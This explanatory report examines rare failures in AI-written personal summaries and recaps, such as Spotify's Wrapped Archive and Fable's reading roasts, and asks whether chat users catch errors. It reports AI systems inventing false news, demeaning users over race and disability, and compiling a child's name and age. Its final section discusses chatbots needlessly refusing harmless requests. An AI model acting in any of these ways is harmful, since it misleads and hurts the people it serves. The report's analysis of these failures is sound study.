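# Rare failures in AI-written personal summaries sent to millions of people

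## How a year-in-review batch is made and why small rates matter

A year-in-review, or recap, is a summary of what one person did with a digital service over the past year, such as the songs they listened to, the miles they ran or the games they played. The music service Spotify, the fitness app Strava, the game platform Steam and the chatbot ChatGPT all offer one. Recaps used to report raw numbers, such as hours listened or workouts logged. According to InfoQ's *Inside Spotify’s 2025 Wrapped Archive*, digital platforms have since moved towards telling stories. In the most developed form of this approach, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes a separate text for each user from that user's data, and the company delivers millions of texts that no person has read. A team that reads a few hundred samples will usually miss a failure that occurs in one text per thousand,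 but with a large enough audience that failure will still reach more than a million people.

In 2025, Spotify added a feature called the Wrapped Archive to Wrapped, its yearly recap. It picked out up to five "remarkable days" from a listener's year and presented a short story about each. Spotify's *Inside the Archive*, written by the engineers who built the feature, puts the total at roughly 1.4 billion stories for around 350 million eligible users.

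Each of those stories is an output, which is one text, image or audio item that a system generates for one user. All the outputs for one release form a batch. A failure is an output that breaks a written rule on accuracy, safety, tone or format, and the failure rate is the share of failures in the batch. Spotify has not published a failure rate for the Archive, so any rate applied to it is an assumption.

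### From listening log to story

A set of rules applied in order of priority, rather than the language model, chose the days from each user's listening history. Some rules picked the day with the most minutes of music or of podcasts, the day with the most first-time artists, or the day when one favourite artist or one genre took up the most time. Others measured departures from habit, such as a spike in older music or the day furthest from the listener's usual taste. Birthdays and New Year's Day were also candidates. The system then ranked the candidates by how good a story they were likely to make and how strongly the data supported them.

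The model received two sets of instructions. The system prompt, which was the same for everyone, required every insight to be traceable to real listening, asked for a witty, sincere and quietly playful tone, and prohibited offensive language and references to drugs, alcohol, sex and violence. The user prompt, which no user writes despite its name, contained the day's listening log, ready-made statistics so the model didn't have to do arithmetic, the listener's overall Wrapped data, the category of the day, the stories already written for that person, and their country, for spelling and vocabulary. The team worked on these prompts daily for more than three months. It learned that the stories became less creative as instructions were added, which suggests that a producer cannot simply write a new rule for every failure it can imagine.

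A frontier model (one of the most capable available) wrote good stories but cost too much to run a billion times. The engineers therefore used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the larger one. They collected stories from the frontier model, reviewed them closely, and fine-tuned a smaller, faster model on the best ones. They then applied Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs and people's choices between them. Spotify reports that people liked the small model's stories about as much as the original's. This is some reassurance about typical quality but little evidence about rare failures, because two models can be equally pleasant to read in a side-by-side test even if one goes badly wrong ten times as often.

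Generation ran continuously for four days. That works out to about 4,000 stories a second, which is consistent with the engineers' figure of "thousands of requests per second". They describe generating each user's stories one at a time, so that earlier stories could inform later ones and the model would not repeat itself. Elsewhere in the same account they describe a user's stories as "generated independently", which is hard to reconcile with this. The difference matters a little because, if an earlier story goes into the prompt for the next, an invented detail or unfortunate phrase can carry over and one user can get several failures.

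The later repairs depended on the storage design. Each user had one row in a database, and each remarkable day had its own column, labelled with the date, so that two stories arriving at the same moment could not overwrite each other. The text itself went into a table organised by user and date, where engineers could find, count or delete any story. The system saved the text before marking the day as complete, so the app could never point a listener to a story that did not exist.

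At an assumed 30 seconds per story, one person would need about 5,800 working years to check them all. Spotify instead drew a random sample of about 165,000, or one story in 8,500, and gave it to judges, which are language models that grade outputs against written rules. Spotify's judges were larger than the model that wrote the stories. They graded accuracy, safety, tone and formatting through several small questions per story rather than one large prompt, and they had to write out their reasoning before giving a score. Both choices made the grades more consistent. Consistent grades can still be wrong, and Spotify doesn't report the judges' sensitivity (the share of true failures they flag) or their false-positive rate (the share of acceptable outputs they wrongly flag). It also doesn't give an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated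 confidence, usually 95%. A sample of 165,000 is large enough to yield a useful upper bound for all but the rarest failures.

When the judges or a human reviewer found a bad story, the engineers searched the whole stored batch for others with the same structure, using database queries and text patterns. They deleted the matches in bulk and changed the guardrails to prevent a repeat.

### The time-zone bug

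The one failure that Spotify describes at length began in the data pipeline, not the language model. Some stories about a listener's Biggest Discovery Day gave the wrong number of newly discovered artists. The rule for picking the day was sound, but a time-zone bug upstream of it occasionally put forward the wrong day, and the model wrote a fluent, confident story about that day.

Spotify does not explain the mechanism, but time zones could be the cause. Suppose someone in Los Angeles starts a long session of unfamiliar music at 6 p.m. on 14 March. In Coordinated Universal Time, which servers commonly use, it is already 1 a.m. on 15 March. A program that uses the server's date would count the session and all its new artists under 15 March, and may pick the wrong day as a result.

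Such a story is a failure because it misstates what the listener did, even though the model followed its prompt faithfully. Testing can miss this kind of error, since a judge that compared the story only with the data in the prompt could well find that the two agreed. Spotify says only that the team discovered the error during evaluation. The team probably found it through something beyond that comparison, perhaps a check against the raw logs or a reviewer who noticed an odd total. The engineers had logged an identifier and full metadata for every story, so they could trace the fault to its source, count the affected stories, fix the pipeline, delete the bad stories and generate new ones, though they did not publish the count.

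The order of those steps also mattered. An input's failure probability is the chance that a single generation from one user's data is a failure. For a listener whose data pointed to the wrong day, that probability was close to one, so running the model again on the same data would have produced another well-written story about the wrong day.

### What one in a thousand comes to

Spotify's engineers use a hypothetical failure rate of 0.1% to show why small rates matter. At that rate, 1.4 billion outputs would include 1.4 million failures, or about four per second over the four-day run.

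The number of people affected depends on how the failures are spread across users. The batch averaged four outputs per user. If every user has exactly four, and each output has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that all four are sound is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. About 0.4% of the 350 million users, or 1.4 million people, would then get at least one failure, and only some 2,100 of them would get more than one. If failures instead always fall on the same people, so that all four of their outputs fail, the same 1.4 million failures would reach 350,000 people.

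| Assumed failure rate | Failures in 1.4 billion outputs | Users affected if failures are independent | Users affected if all four of a user's outputs fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 million | 13.8 million | 3.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 350,000 |
| 0.01% | 140,000 | 140,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 350 |

A real batch falls somewhere between the last two columns, depending on the cause of the failures. The time-zone bug, as Spotify describes it, belongs near the independent case, because a listener has at most one Biggest Discovery Day. Failures caused by obscene song titles are less independent, because a listener's favourite songs may turn up in several stories.

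The totals also mean little unless we know what kind of failure they count. A story that credits a listener with 31 new artists instead of 27 is a nuisance. A jibe about the race of the authors someone reads, like those the book app Fable sent to some users at the end of 2024, is much worse, and 1,400 of them would be a scandal. A producer can account for this by sorting failures into severity classes. Failures in the same class do comparable harm and share a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate in that class at which the batch may go out.

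### How a batch differs from a chat

In a chat, the user writes to the model and can reply to its answer. A batch shifts some control from the user to the producer.

The producer has every input before generation starts, unlike a chatbot company, which can't list in advance what people will type. It can therefore search its users' records beforehand for sparse histories, impossible dates or song titles that contain slurs. Companies already apply some filters of this kind. For 2025 Wrapped as a whole, Spotify required a listener to have streamed at least 30 songs for more than 30 seconds each. YouTube required a minimum amount of watch history for its 2025 Recap and excluded supervised accounts and children under 13, according to its help page.

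However, a summary can match an account's data and still be wrong about the person, because other people may use the account. GeekRadar's *YouTube Recap can look back six years* (2026) points out that a family's viewing on a shared television can count towards whichever profile is signed in. Sharma (2026), in *Your Spotify Wrapped 2026 is now out*, makes a similar complaint about a Spotify account that a toddler had used all year.

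Every output in a batch also exists before anyone sees it, so there is time before the release date to apply a gate, a check that an output or a whole batch must pass before users see it. A chatbot's checks have to be quick because the user is waiting for the answer. If an output in a batch fails, the producer can show a fallback, a safe replacement such as fixed text with the numbers filled in. Spotify searched the full batch for known patterns, but its judges evaluated only the sample.

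Users don't write a prompt for these summaries, so a producer cannot blame a bad output on a strange or hostile question. Users may also be unable to request a better summary. According to YouTube's 2025 help page, a user can delete a Recap but cannot refresh or edit it.

A year-in-review batch uses one prompt template and one model for everyone, so only the data vary. Chatbots usually share a model and instructions too, but each user's messages take the conversation in a different direction. In a batch, a flaw in the template or pipeline repeats wherever similar data occur, so a single query can often find all the copies.

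Finally, a batch may reach everyone at once. Spotify launches Wrapped worldwide at a single moment. Its engineers added computing capacity hours ahead and ran simulated traffic through the system, because capacity added in response to real demand would come too late. Complaints about bad outputs also come too late, since millions of people may have opened their stories by the time the first reports arrive. A producer can instead release by region. YouTube's *Made for you, by you* announced the company's first Recap in 2025, starting in North America, with the rest of the world to follow that week. A staged release goes further by delivering to a small share of users first, then to more if no problem appears. A rollout by region gives that protection only if someone looks for failures before the next region is added.

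### The recaps of December 2026

The 2026 editions of both recaps are now live. Google, which owns YouTube, announced Recap on 1 December in *Look back at your year with YouTube Recap* (2026), and Wrapped followed on 2 December. Simons (2026), in *The 2026 YouTube and YouTube Music Recaps are here*, counts 13 cards in Recap, including top channels, favourite topics by time of day, a three-round trivia game and a look back over the previous six years.

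It is harder to establish how much of either a language model writes. For YouTube, the best evidence concerns 2025. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Launches First Annual Recap Feature For All Users* reports that, according to company representatives, the team used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to analyse patterns in watch history and build a structured recap from them. This shows that a model sorted the data, but not that it wrote the text users saw. The personality cards in that edition drew on a fixed list of types, and YouTube's help page describes 14 of them, from the Adventurer to the Wonder Seeker. A person can read 14 descriptions before launch, but a user could still be given the wrong one. YouTube also mentions nine rounds of feedback and more than 50 concept tests, but those concern the feature's design and do not provide a failure rate. For 2026, neither Simons nor GeekRadar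 reports any AI-written text. GeekRadar does note that this year's labels, such as "focus" or "creativity" for a whole year of viewing, are interpretations. Someone who watched furniture-repair videos all winter, for example, may only have needed to fix a chair.

It is similarly unclear whether Spotify's new edition uses a language model. Its Sound Status feature assigns each listener one of six statuses, which people can check in advance, as with YouTube's types. Your Year as a Book is more likely to use one, since it gives each listener a unique book title based on the genres and themes of their year. Nobody could write that many titles by hand, although a program that combines stock phrases could produce them. Sharma does not say which method Spotify used, and does not list the Archive among the returning features. A title of a few words has less room for a false claim than a story does.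 Even so, if Spotify made one title for each person in an audience the size of the Archive's and 0.1% of them failed, 350,000 titles would be bad.

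## What has gone wrong and which users it hit

Spotify appears to have dropped AI-written stories from the 2026 Wrapped. ifanr's *你的音乐年度报告，怎么越来越有 AI 味了？* (2026) cites a Fast Company report that Spotify replaced them with richer data and small games, such as opening a pack of cards to find the year's top artist. ifanr does not mention any failure as the reason. The change makes it a little less likely that a model wrote the new book titles.

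The best-documented failures come from other companies. Not all of them involved recaps, but in each case a system put together something for one user and nobody read it first. The failures have five main causes: wrong source data (as in Spotify's time-zone bug), invented content, a tone instruction that has unintended effects, a sensitive inference about someone, and accurate content that hurts the person who receives it. Each of the other four causes also has at least one well-known case.

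### Invented content

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's newer devices, included a tool that condensed phone notifications into a line or two. In December 2024 it turned a BBC News alert into the false statement that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, records another case, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". MacTech (2025) lists two more from sport. One summary named the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before the final had started, and another falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

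According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December 2024, and Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025. It kept them for other apps but displayed them in italics. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No amount of sampling could show that a system meets that standard.

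None of these accounts includes a count of false summaries, and Apple may not have had one. Willison understands that the summaries were generated on each device by a small model with about three billion parameters (adjustable numbers). If so, Apple's engineers, unlike Spotify's, may have had no central store of summaries to search.

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports a test in which Apple's model summarised 900 ambiguous social scenarios. The model made up an association in 15% of cases, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, invented associations in only 6% of cases, so small size alone does not explain Apple's rate. The researchers made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so real notifications may well produce fewer inventions.

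The Washington Post knew of problems with its personalised podcasts before it launched them in December 2025. The scripts were AI-generated and based on the paper's journalism. Users chose the topics and hosts, so they had more say than the recipient of a recap. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that within 48 hours staff had found invented and misattributed quotes, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. Three days later, Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, revealed that between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed in three rounds of internal testing. The review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help. The product team recommended release anyway, with a label warning of errors, and a spokesperson stressed that the podcasts were in beta, a public trial.

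Those percentages are alarming but hard to interpret. Testers could only pass or fail a script, and were told to fail it when in doubt. Errors in the released podcasts ranged from mispronounced words to fabricated quotes, and a pass rate does not show how many scripts had each kind of error.

### A tone instruction that misfires

Fable, an app for tracking and discussing books, used an OpenAI model to write short summaries of its users' reading that included a playful "roast" of the reader. On 29 December 2024 Tiana Trammell, a reader in Detroit who had just finished three books by Black authors, opened a summary that ended: "Don’t forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?" The writer Danny Groves's summary called him a "diversity devotee" and asked if he was "ever in the mood for a straight, cis white man’s perspective". Both appear in Wired's *A Book App Used AI to ‘Roast’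 Its Users* (2025). The Star's *Fable, a book app, makes changes after offensive AI messages*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes another summary, which told a reader of books about people with disabilities that their choices "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth".

Fable apologised and at first removed only the roast. It also promised to label the summaries as AI-generated and to add an opt-out and a thumbs-down button. By 3 January 2025 it had decided to withdraw the reading summaries and two other AI features.

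The company already had filters for offensive language and topics, but they failed. They may have missed the line about white authors because it contains no slur or obscenity, so a program that looks for bad words would let it through. The line is insulting because it suggests that reading Black authors is a habit to correct. The model was probably following its instructions to write a roast, and a roast based only on a list of books will tend to mock whatever stands out in the list.

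Landymore points out in *Book App Alarmed as Its AI Starts Mocking Users for Reading Books* that nobody outside Fable knows how many people got such summaries. The Star reported that Fable counted two users. That looks low, because the press quoted at least three people's summaries, and Trammell told Wired that she had received several messages about remarks on disability and sexual orientation. Perhaps Fable counted only some of the complaints, or judged some of the remarks acceptable. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of summaries.

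Tone can also go slightly wrong for a much larger audience. Spotify's 2024 Wrapped included an AI podcast, made with Google's NotebookLM, in which two synthetic hosts chatted about a user's listening and complimented the user's taste. According to ifanr, users complained that it had displaced the statistics they liked and sometimes misread their habits. They also made fun of genre labels such as "Pink Pilates Princess Strut Pop". Participation in Wrapped grew by 10% that year, the slowest growth in five years, and by 20% in 2025, the year of the Archive. So much else changed between the two editions that these figures are weak evidence about the effect of AI text.

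### A sensitive inference

In early September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. She did not name the girl, and says she had not named her in any earlier post on the account. When she returned to the video on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested that she ask, "Who's the child passenger?"

In *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, Dupré (2026) reports that when Robins clicked on the suggested question, the answer named both daughters. Another suggested question produced their ages, with a timeline drawn from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a grandmother's post of one girl as a newborn. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) quotes the video that made the case famous, in which Robins also describes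 a line about "pinpointing" her location. Meta responded that it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue behind the questions. The number of other parents who saw similar questions is unknown.

Robins had to click to get the answers, but she had not thought of the questions. Relatives had posted most of the information over several years, and the harm came from gathering it in one place, next to a video of the child. If the names and ages were right, a fact-check would have found no errors.

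A recap could include a similar inference from its own data. A fitness app that jokes about a three-month gap in someone's running may be drawing attention to an illness or a pregnancy. The Fable summary also relied on an inference. Trammell told the New York Times that she was upset by "the presumption that I do not read outside of my own race".

### Accurate content that hurts

The oldest case, from December 2014, involved no language model. Facebook was encouraging users to share a Year in Review, an album of photos from their year. The web designer Eric Meyer had avoided making one because his six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, had died that June. Facebook still showed him an advertisement for the feature, with her picture and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" It kept reappearing in his feed with different festive backgrounds.

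Meyer (2014), in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, conceded that the photo was accurate ("True enough"). It was a genuine picture of his own child from that year. An accuracy check would have passed it because it matched the record. A more thorough check, with access to everything Meyer had posted, would also have passed it unless it had a rule to look for signs of a death. The photo was cruel because of his situation, and many other people enjoyed the same kind of album.

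PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) explains that Facebook's Year in Review app favoured posts that had drawn the most engagement, whatever the circumstances. This was a plausible way to find happy pictures, but a photo can also collect hundreds of reactions because friends are sorry. Jonathan Gheller, the product manager, apologised and added that the app "was awesome for a lot of people", according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). He was probably right, but a survey of average satisfaction would have shown only that and missed the people the app upset.

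The same thing happens after a break-up. Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 adult Facebook users in the United States about unexpected, upsetting encounters with content about an ex-partner. Ten had come across painful memories in On This Day, a feature that brings back old posts. Six described encounters in the main News Feed, and eleven in shared spaces such as a mutual friend's photo. One man going through a difficult divorce saw an old message from his wife calling him the best husband ever, which he had been glad to get at the time. The researchers conclude that fixed measures of "good" content, such as positive reactions and many comments, can backfire.

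Because they recruited people who had already had such an encounter, their study can't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that complaints will understate it. Most participants held Facebook responsible, but some blamed themselves for not having deleted enough, and people who blame themselves have little reason to complain. The available controls didn't solve the problem either. Only four of the 19 participants actively used the unfriend or block features. The man with the old message learned during his interview that he could block his ex-wife from On This Day, but he wasn't sure he wanted to, because it felt like erasing 13 years of his life.

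In the comments beneath Meyer's post, other bereaved users gave similar accounts, though these come only from people who felt moved to reply. Several users had been shown a parent who had died. One man's holiday picture showed him with his wife of less than a year and the man she had since left him for. Another reader proposed a simple filter that would skip any photo where at least 10% of the comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences". That might well have spared Meyer, and a current language model could judge the comments with more subtlety. It would probably not have helped the man whose wife had left, because his friends had no reason to offer condolences when he posted the picture. Leaving out a sad period can hurt too. Someone whose mother had died in February found that their review began in the spring, and felt Facebook was erasing the loss.

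Music is at least as likely to bring back a bad day, and a listening log contains fewer signs of one than a page of comments does. ifanr cites a 2007 experiment by Petr Janata and colleagues in which, on average, about 30% of the songs played called up memories from the participants' own lives. If a listener played one singer for six hours on the day of a funeral, the Archive could have picked that day and told a witty story about it with every figure correct.

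### Why failures fall on some groups more than others

An overall failure rate is an average across users, and in these cases the risk was very uneven. Trammell's history with Fable is almost an experiment. Around Christmas she read holiday books and received holiday-themed summaries. A few days later, after three books by Black authors, she received the insult. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, only the books had changed. The other offensive summaries that users reported also concerned race, disability or sexuality. People are more likely to post an insult about race than a clumsy joke about thrillers, so we can't conclude from the reports that everyone else's summaries were fine, but the pattern fits how a roast would work.

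AI Forensics found uneven treatment in a more controlled test. It had Apple's model summarise 200 generated news stories and counted how often the summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity. They did so in 53% of cases when the protagonist was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In a test of this size, the gap between 53% and 64% may be partly due to chance, but the gap between 53% and over 80% is harder to explain that way.

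A small group can account for all of a batch's failures without making the average look bad. Suppose that 0.5% of users belong to a group for whom 20% of outputs are failures, and that nobody else gets any. The overall failure rate is then

0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

In a batch the size of the Archive, the group would contain 1.75 million people. With four outputs each, they would receive 7 million outputs, including 1.4 million failures. If each person's four outputs fail independently, the chance of getting at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so about 1.03 million people would get at least one. Some 316,000 would get more than one. If the same failures were spread evenly over all users, about 2,100 people would get more than one.

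The overall figure would also mislead anyone testing the batch. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random outputs would see about five from the group and, on average, one failure, with a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The reviewer could easily dismiss one bad story in 1,000 as a fluke. The argument for sampling by group is that 1,000 outputs from this group alone would contain about 200 failures.

To do this, a producer has to know which groups to look at. Fable could have sorted its books by subject and read the summaries for each subject. That would have been better than sorting its readers by guessing their race or disability, which is sensitive. Bereaved listeners are much harder to find, since a music service has no record of who has died.

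### Four severity classes

Knowing the cause of a failure helps an engineer fix it, but is a poor guide to how serious the failure is. Invented content, for example, can be a wrong song title or a false report that someone has shot himself. The following rubric therefore sorts failures by harm. It is a proposal based on the cases above, not an industry standard.

| Severity class | What belongs in it | Example |
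|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Content that could put someone in danger, or that exposes private information about a child or another vulnerable person | Meta AI's answer naming Robins's two daughters |
| 2. Serious | Content that demeans someone over race, disability, sexuality or a similar trait, makes a damaging false claim about a real person, or celebrates an apparent loss | Fable's advice to read "the occasional white author" |
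| 3. Moderate | A false statement about the user's year that does no serious harm | A Spotify story with the wrong number of newly discovered artists |
| 4. Minor | A harmless breach of a rule on tone or format | A genre label that the listener cannot make sense of |

An output that breaks several rules goes into the most severe class that applies. The person harmed may be someone other than the user. Apple's false summary about Nadal belongs in Class 2 because of what it claimed about him, even if it didn't affect the phone's owner. When two graders disagree, the more severe class is the safer choice, as long as they record the disagreement. Without that record, the results will be as hard to interpret as the Washington Post's, which didn't separate doubtful scripts from plainly bad ones.

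Meyer's case also belongs in Class 2, but a grader can apply the rule about losses only when the data contain some sign of one, such as a photo surrounded by condolences. A cheerful story about the day of a funeral would pass if the log contained only songs, so it would not count towards the failure rate. The product's design has to protect people from that kind of harm. Meyer suggested that Facebook ask people whether they wanted to see their year, and leave out the picture until they said yes.

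## Whether conversation lets users catch and correct failures

A chatbot has less need than Facebook's Year in Review to ask permission first, because the user starts the exchange. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT chooses the subject, often expects only a draft, and can object, rephrase or leave if the answer is bad. So a higher failure rate seems acceptable for a chatbot than for a recap, whose recipient can do little except complain afterwards.

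If a share *f* of a chatbot's answers are failures, and users notice and correct a share *c* of those, the share that stays wrong is *f* × (1 − *c*). Users correct almost none of a recap's failures, so a chatbot can have about 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) times the recap's failure rate and leave the same share uncorrected. If users corrected half of the chatbot's failures, it could have double the recap's rate. They would have to correct 90% to justify ten times the rate.

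### How often users object

The largest count comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million, whose users got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Claude labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure, under a broad definition that included answers that missed the user's goal. In 79% of the failed conversations the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem. It was visible in 12% and mixed in the other 9%.

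If every visible or mixed failure led to a correction, *c* would be 21%, and a chatbot could have only about 1.3 times the recap's failure rate. That value of *c* is generous because a complaint doesn't guarantee a better answer, but it may also be too low because people can notice an error and leave without saying so. The most common pattern among the failures was an abrupt end to the conversation, and logs don't record whether the person was satisfied, gave up or found the answer elsewhere. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations contained only one user message. Among the longer ones, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%, which would let a chatbot have twice the recap's failure rate.

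The models in those logs are old. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the test design made that likely, because each exchange ended with the model's answer, before a user could object.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report more encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. This is consistent with the WildChat count, because the people they studied had all sent another message, and a disappointing answer is a good reason to do so. They also counted requests for more detail as negative feedback, and such a request doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong.

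Some users object far more than others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that 59% of failures were visible among the users most skilled with AI, against 12% among the least skilled. The comparison is partly circular, because the labelling model counted refining an answer as a sign of skill and passively accepting one as a sign of inexperience. Highly skilled users were also rare in the logs, so a producer can't count on them to find its errors.

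People may also check less when the text looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 longer conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users refined or built on earlier answers in 85.7% of them. But when Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. These differences are small, and people may have tested the results outside the chat.

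### Whether users can tell that an answer is wrong

Logs can't show whether a silent user believed a false answer. Experiments can, because the researchers know which answers are false.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered them again. The assistant argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four, depending on the group. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, so they evidently couldn't tell whether their assistant was reliable.

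This was close to a worst case, since the researchers had instructed the model to be persuasive and allowed it to make things up. Still, a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer did, so being able to question a chatbot may make a falsehood more convincing rather than easier to catch.

Outside the laboratory, people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and nobody gives them the correct answer afterwards. Readers of a recap know more about the subject, because it is their own life, and would probably notice a story about a singer they had never heard of. But few listeners could say how many new artists they played on 14 March, so listeners would have missed many of Spotify's wrong counts.

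In experiments with simpler forms of advice, people also often failed to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was wrong a quarter of the time, and participants overrode the wrong advice in only 35% to 44% of cases, depending on the interface. About two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice, so a chatbot that gave way to every objection would replace some good answers with bad ones. Expertise helped a little in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring. When an AI's label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online crowdworkers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion did better on the same questions.

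Even a user who has doubts may not act on them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 participants did three tasks, including ranking survival equipment. A small group hesitated over the ranking, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted the wrong order anyway. The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors. Ordinary chatbots don't, but they can also confidently explain something false.

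Correction works well when the user already has the answer. In an exchange from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether it was 12.167, and ChatGPT apologised and agreed.

### How errors build up over a conversation

A conversation can also cause failures that a single request would not. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks whose complete instructions had been split into pieces. In one, a simulated user asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later said how many snowballs he could make in an hour and how many melted. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task. Scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived one message at a time. Models kept about 95% of their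 original score when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the instructions explained little of the drop.

The drop in scores came mainly from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on that answer when new information arrived.

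*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that these simulated users were too passive because they did not correct wrong assumptions. Adding a second model to restate what the user meant recovered much of the lost performance. A user who objects promptly might therefore do much better than the 39% suggests. Laban and colleagues argue, however, that real conversations are probably worse than their simulations, in which the model always had all the facts by the end. The WildChat logs partly support this view, because many users there did not object to failures.

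Newer tests show smaller losses. Laban's team repeated the experiment with later models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, most of them with access to a document search. With search, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, so this weakness may not last.

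In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5's score also fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, although the follow-ups may have been harder. Failures can be more severe in long editing sessions. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026) summarises a Microsoft Research experiment in which leading models lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. Rare but catastrophic failures caused most of the loss, so a user could see many good edits before a disastrous one.

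Laban's team advises people whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new chat with a summary of everything they have asked for. Few people seem to do this. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) includes a small survey in which 94% of participants said they corrected a chatbot by sending another message, and 24% said they started again.

A recap avoids most of these problems because the producer puts all the information into one prompt. Spotify's Archive was a partial exception if its prompts included the user's earlier stories.

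### When the user is in crisis

Chatbot conversations also include rare situations in which a bad answer could contribute to a death. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The three shares would then represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

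These figures count users in distress, not model failures. ChatGPT may have answered most of these people well, and OpenAI did not publish the share it answered badly. The company reported that an update had cut undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, but gave no starting rate. The updated model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the other 9% can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received a harmful response in a given week, that would be 12,000 people.

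Many of these users would be unable to correct the model. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Such a user might welcome an answer that agreed with them, so the conversation would contain no complaint.

The danger can also develop across messages that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs. A separate model writes short, temporary notes so that ChatGPT can recognise a serious risk in a later conversation. In tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. A recap can't draw someone into a delusion over weeks of messages, but a person can still read a single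 story on a very bad day.

### What a needless refusal costs

A cautious chatbot will sometimes refuse a harmless request. The user doesn't get an answer they may need urgently, but they can see the refusal and rephrase the request. In the logs that Liu, Zhang and Choi examined, refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common among answers that drew negative feedback. But *WildReward* (2026) notes that users often react negatively even when the model was right to refuse, so complaints don't reliably show which refusals were needless.

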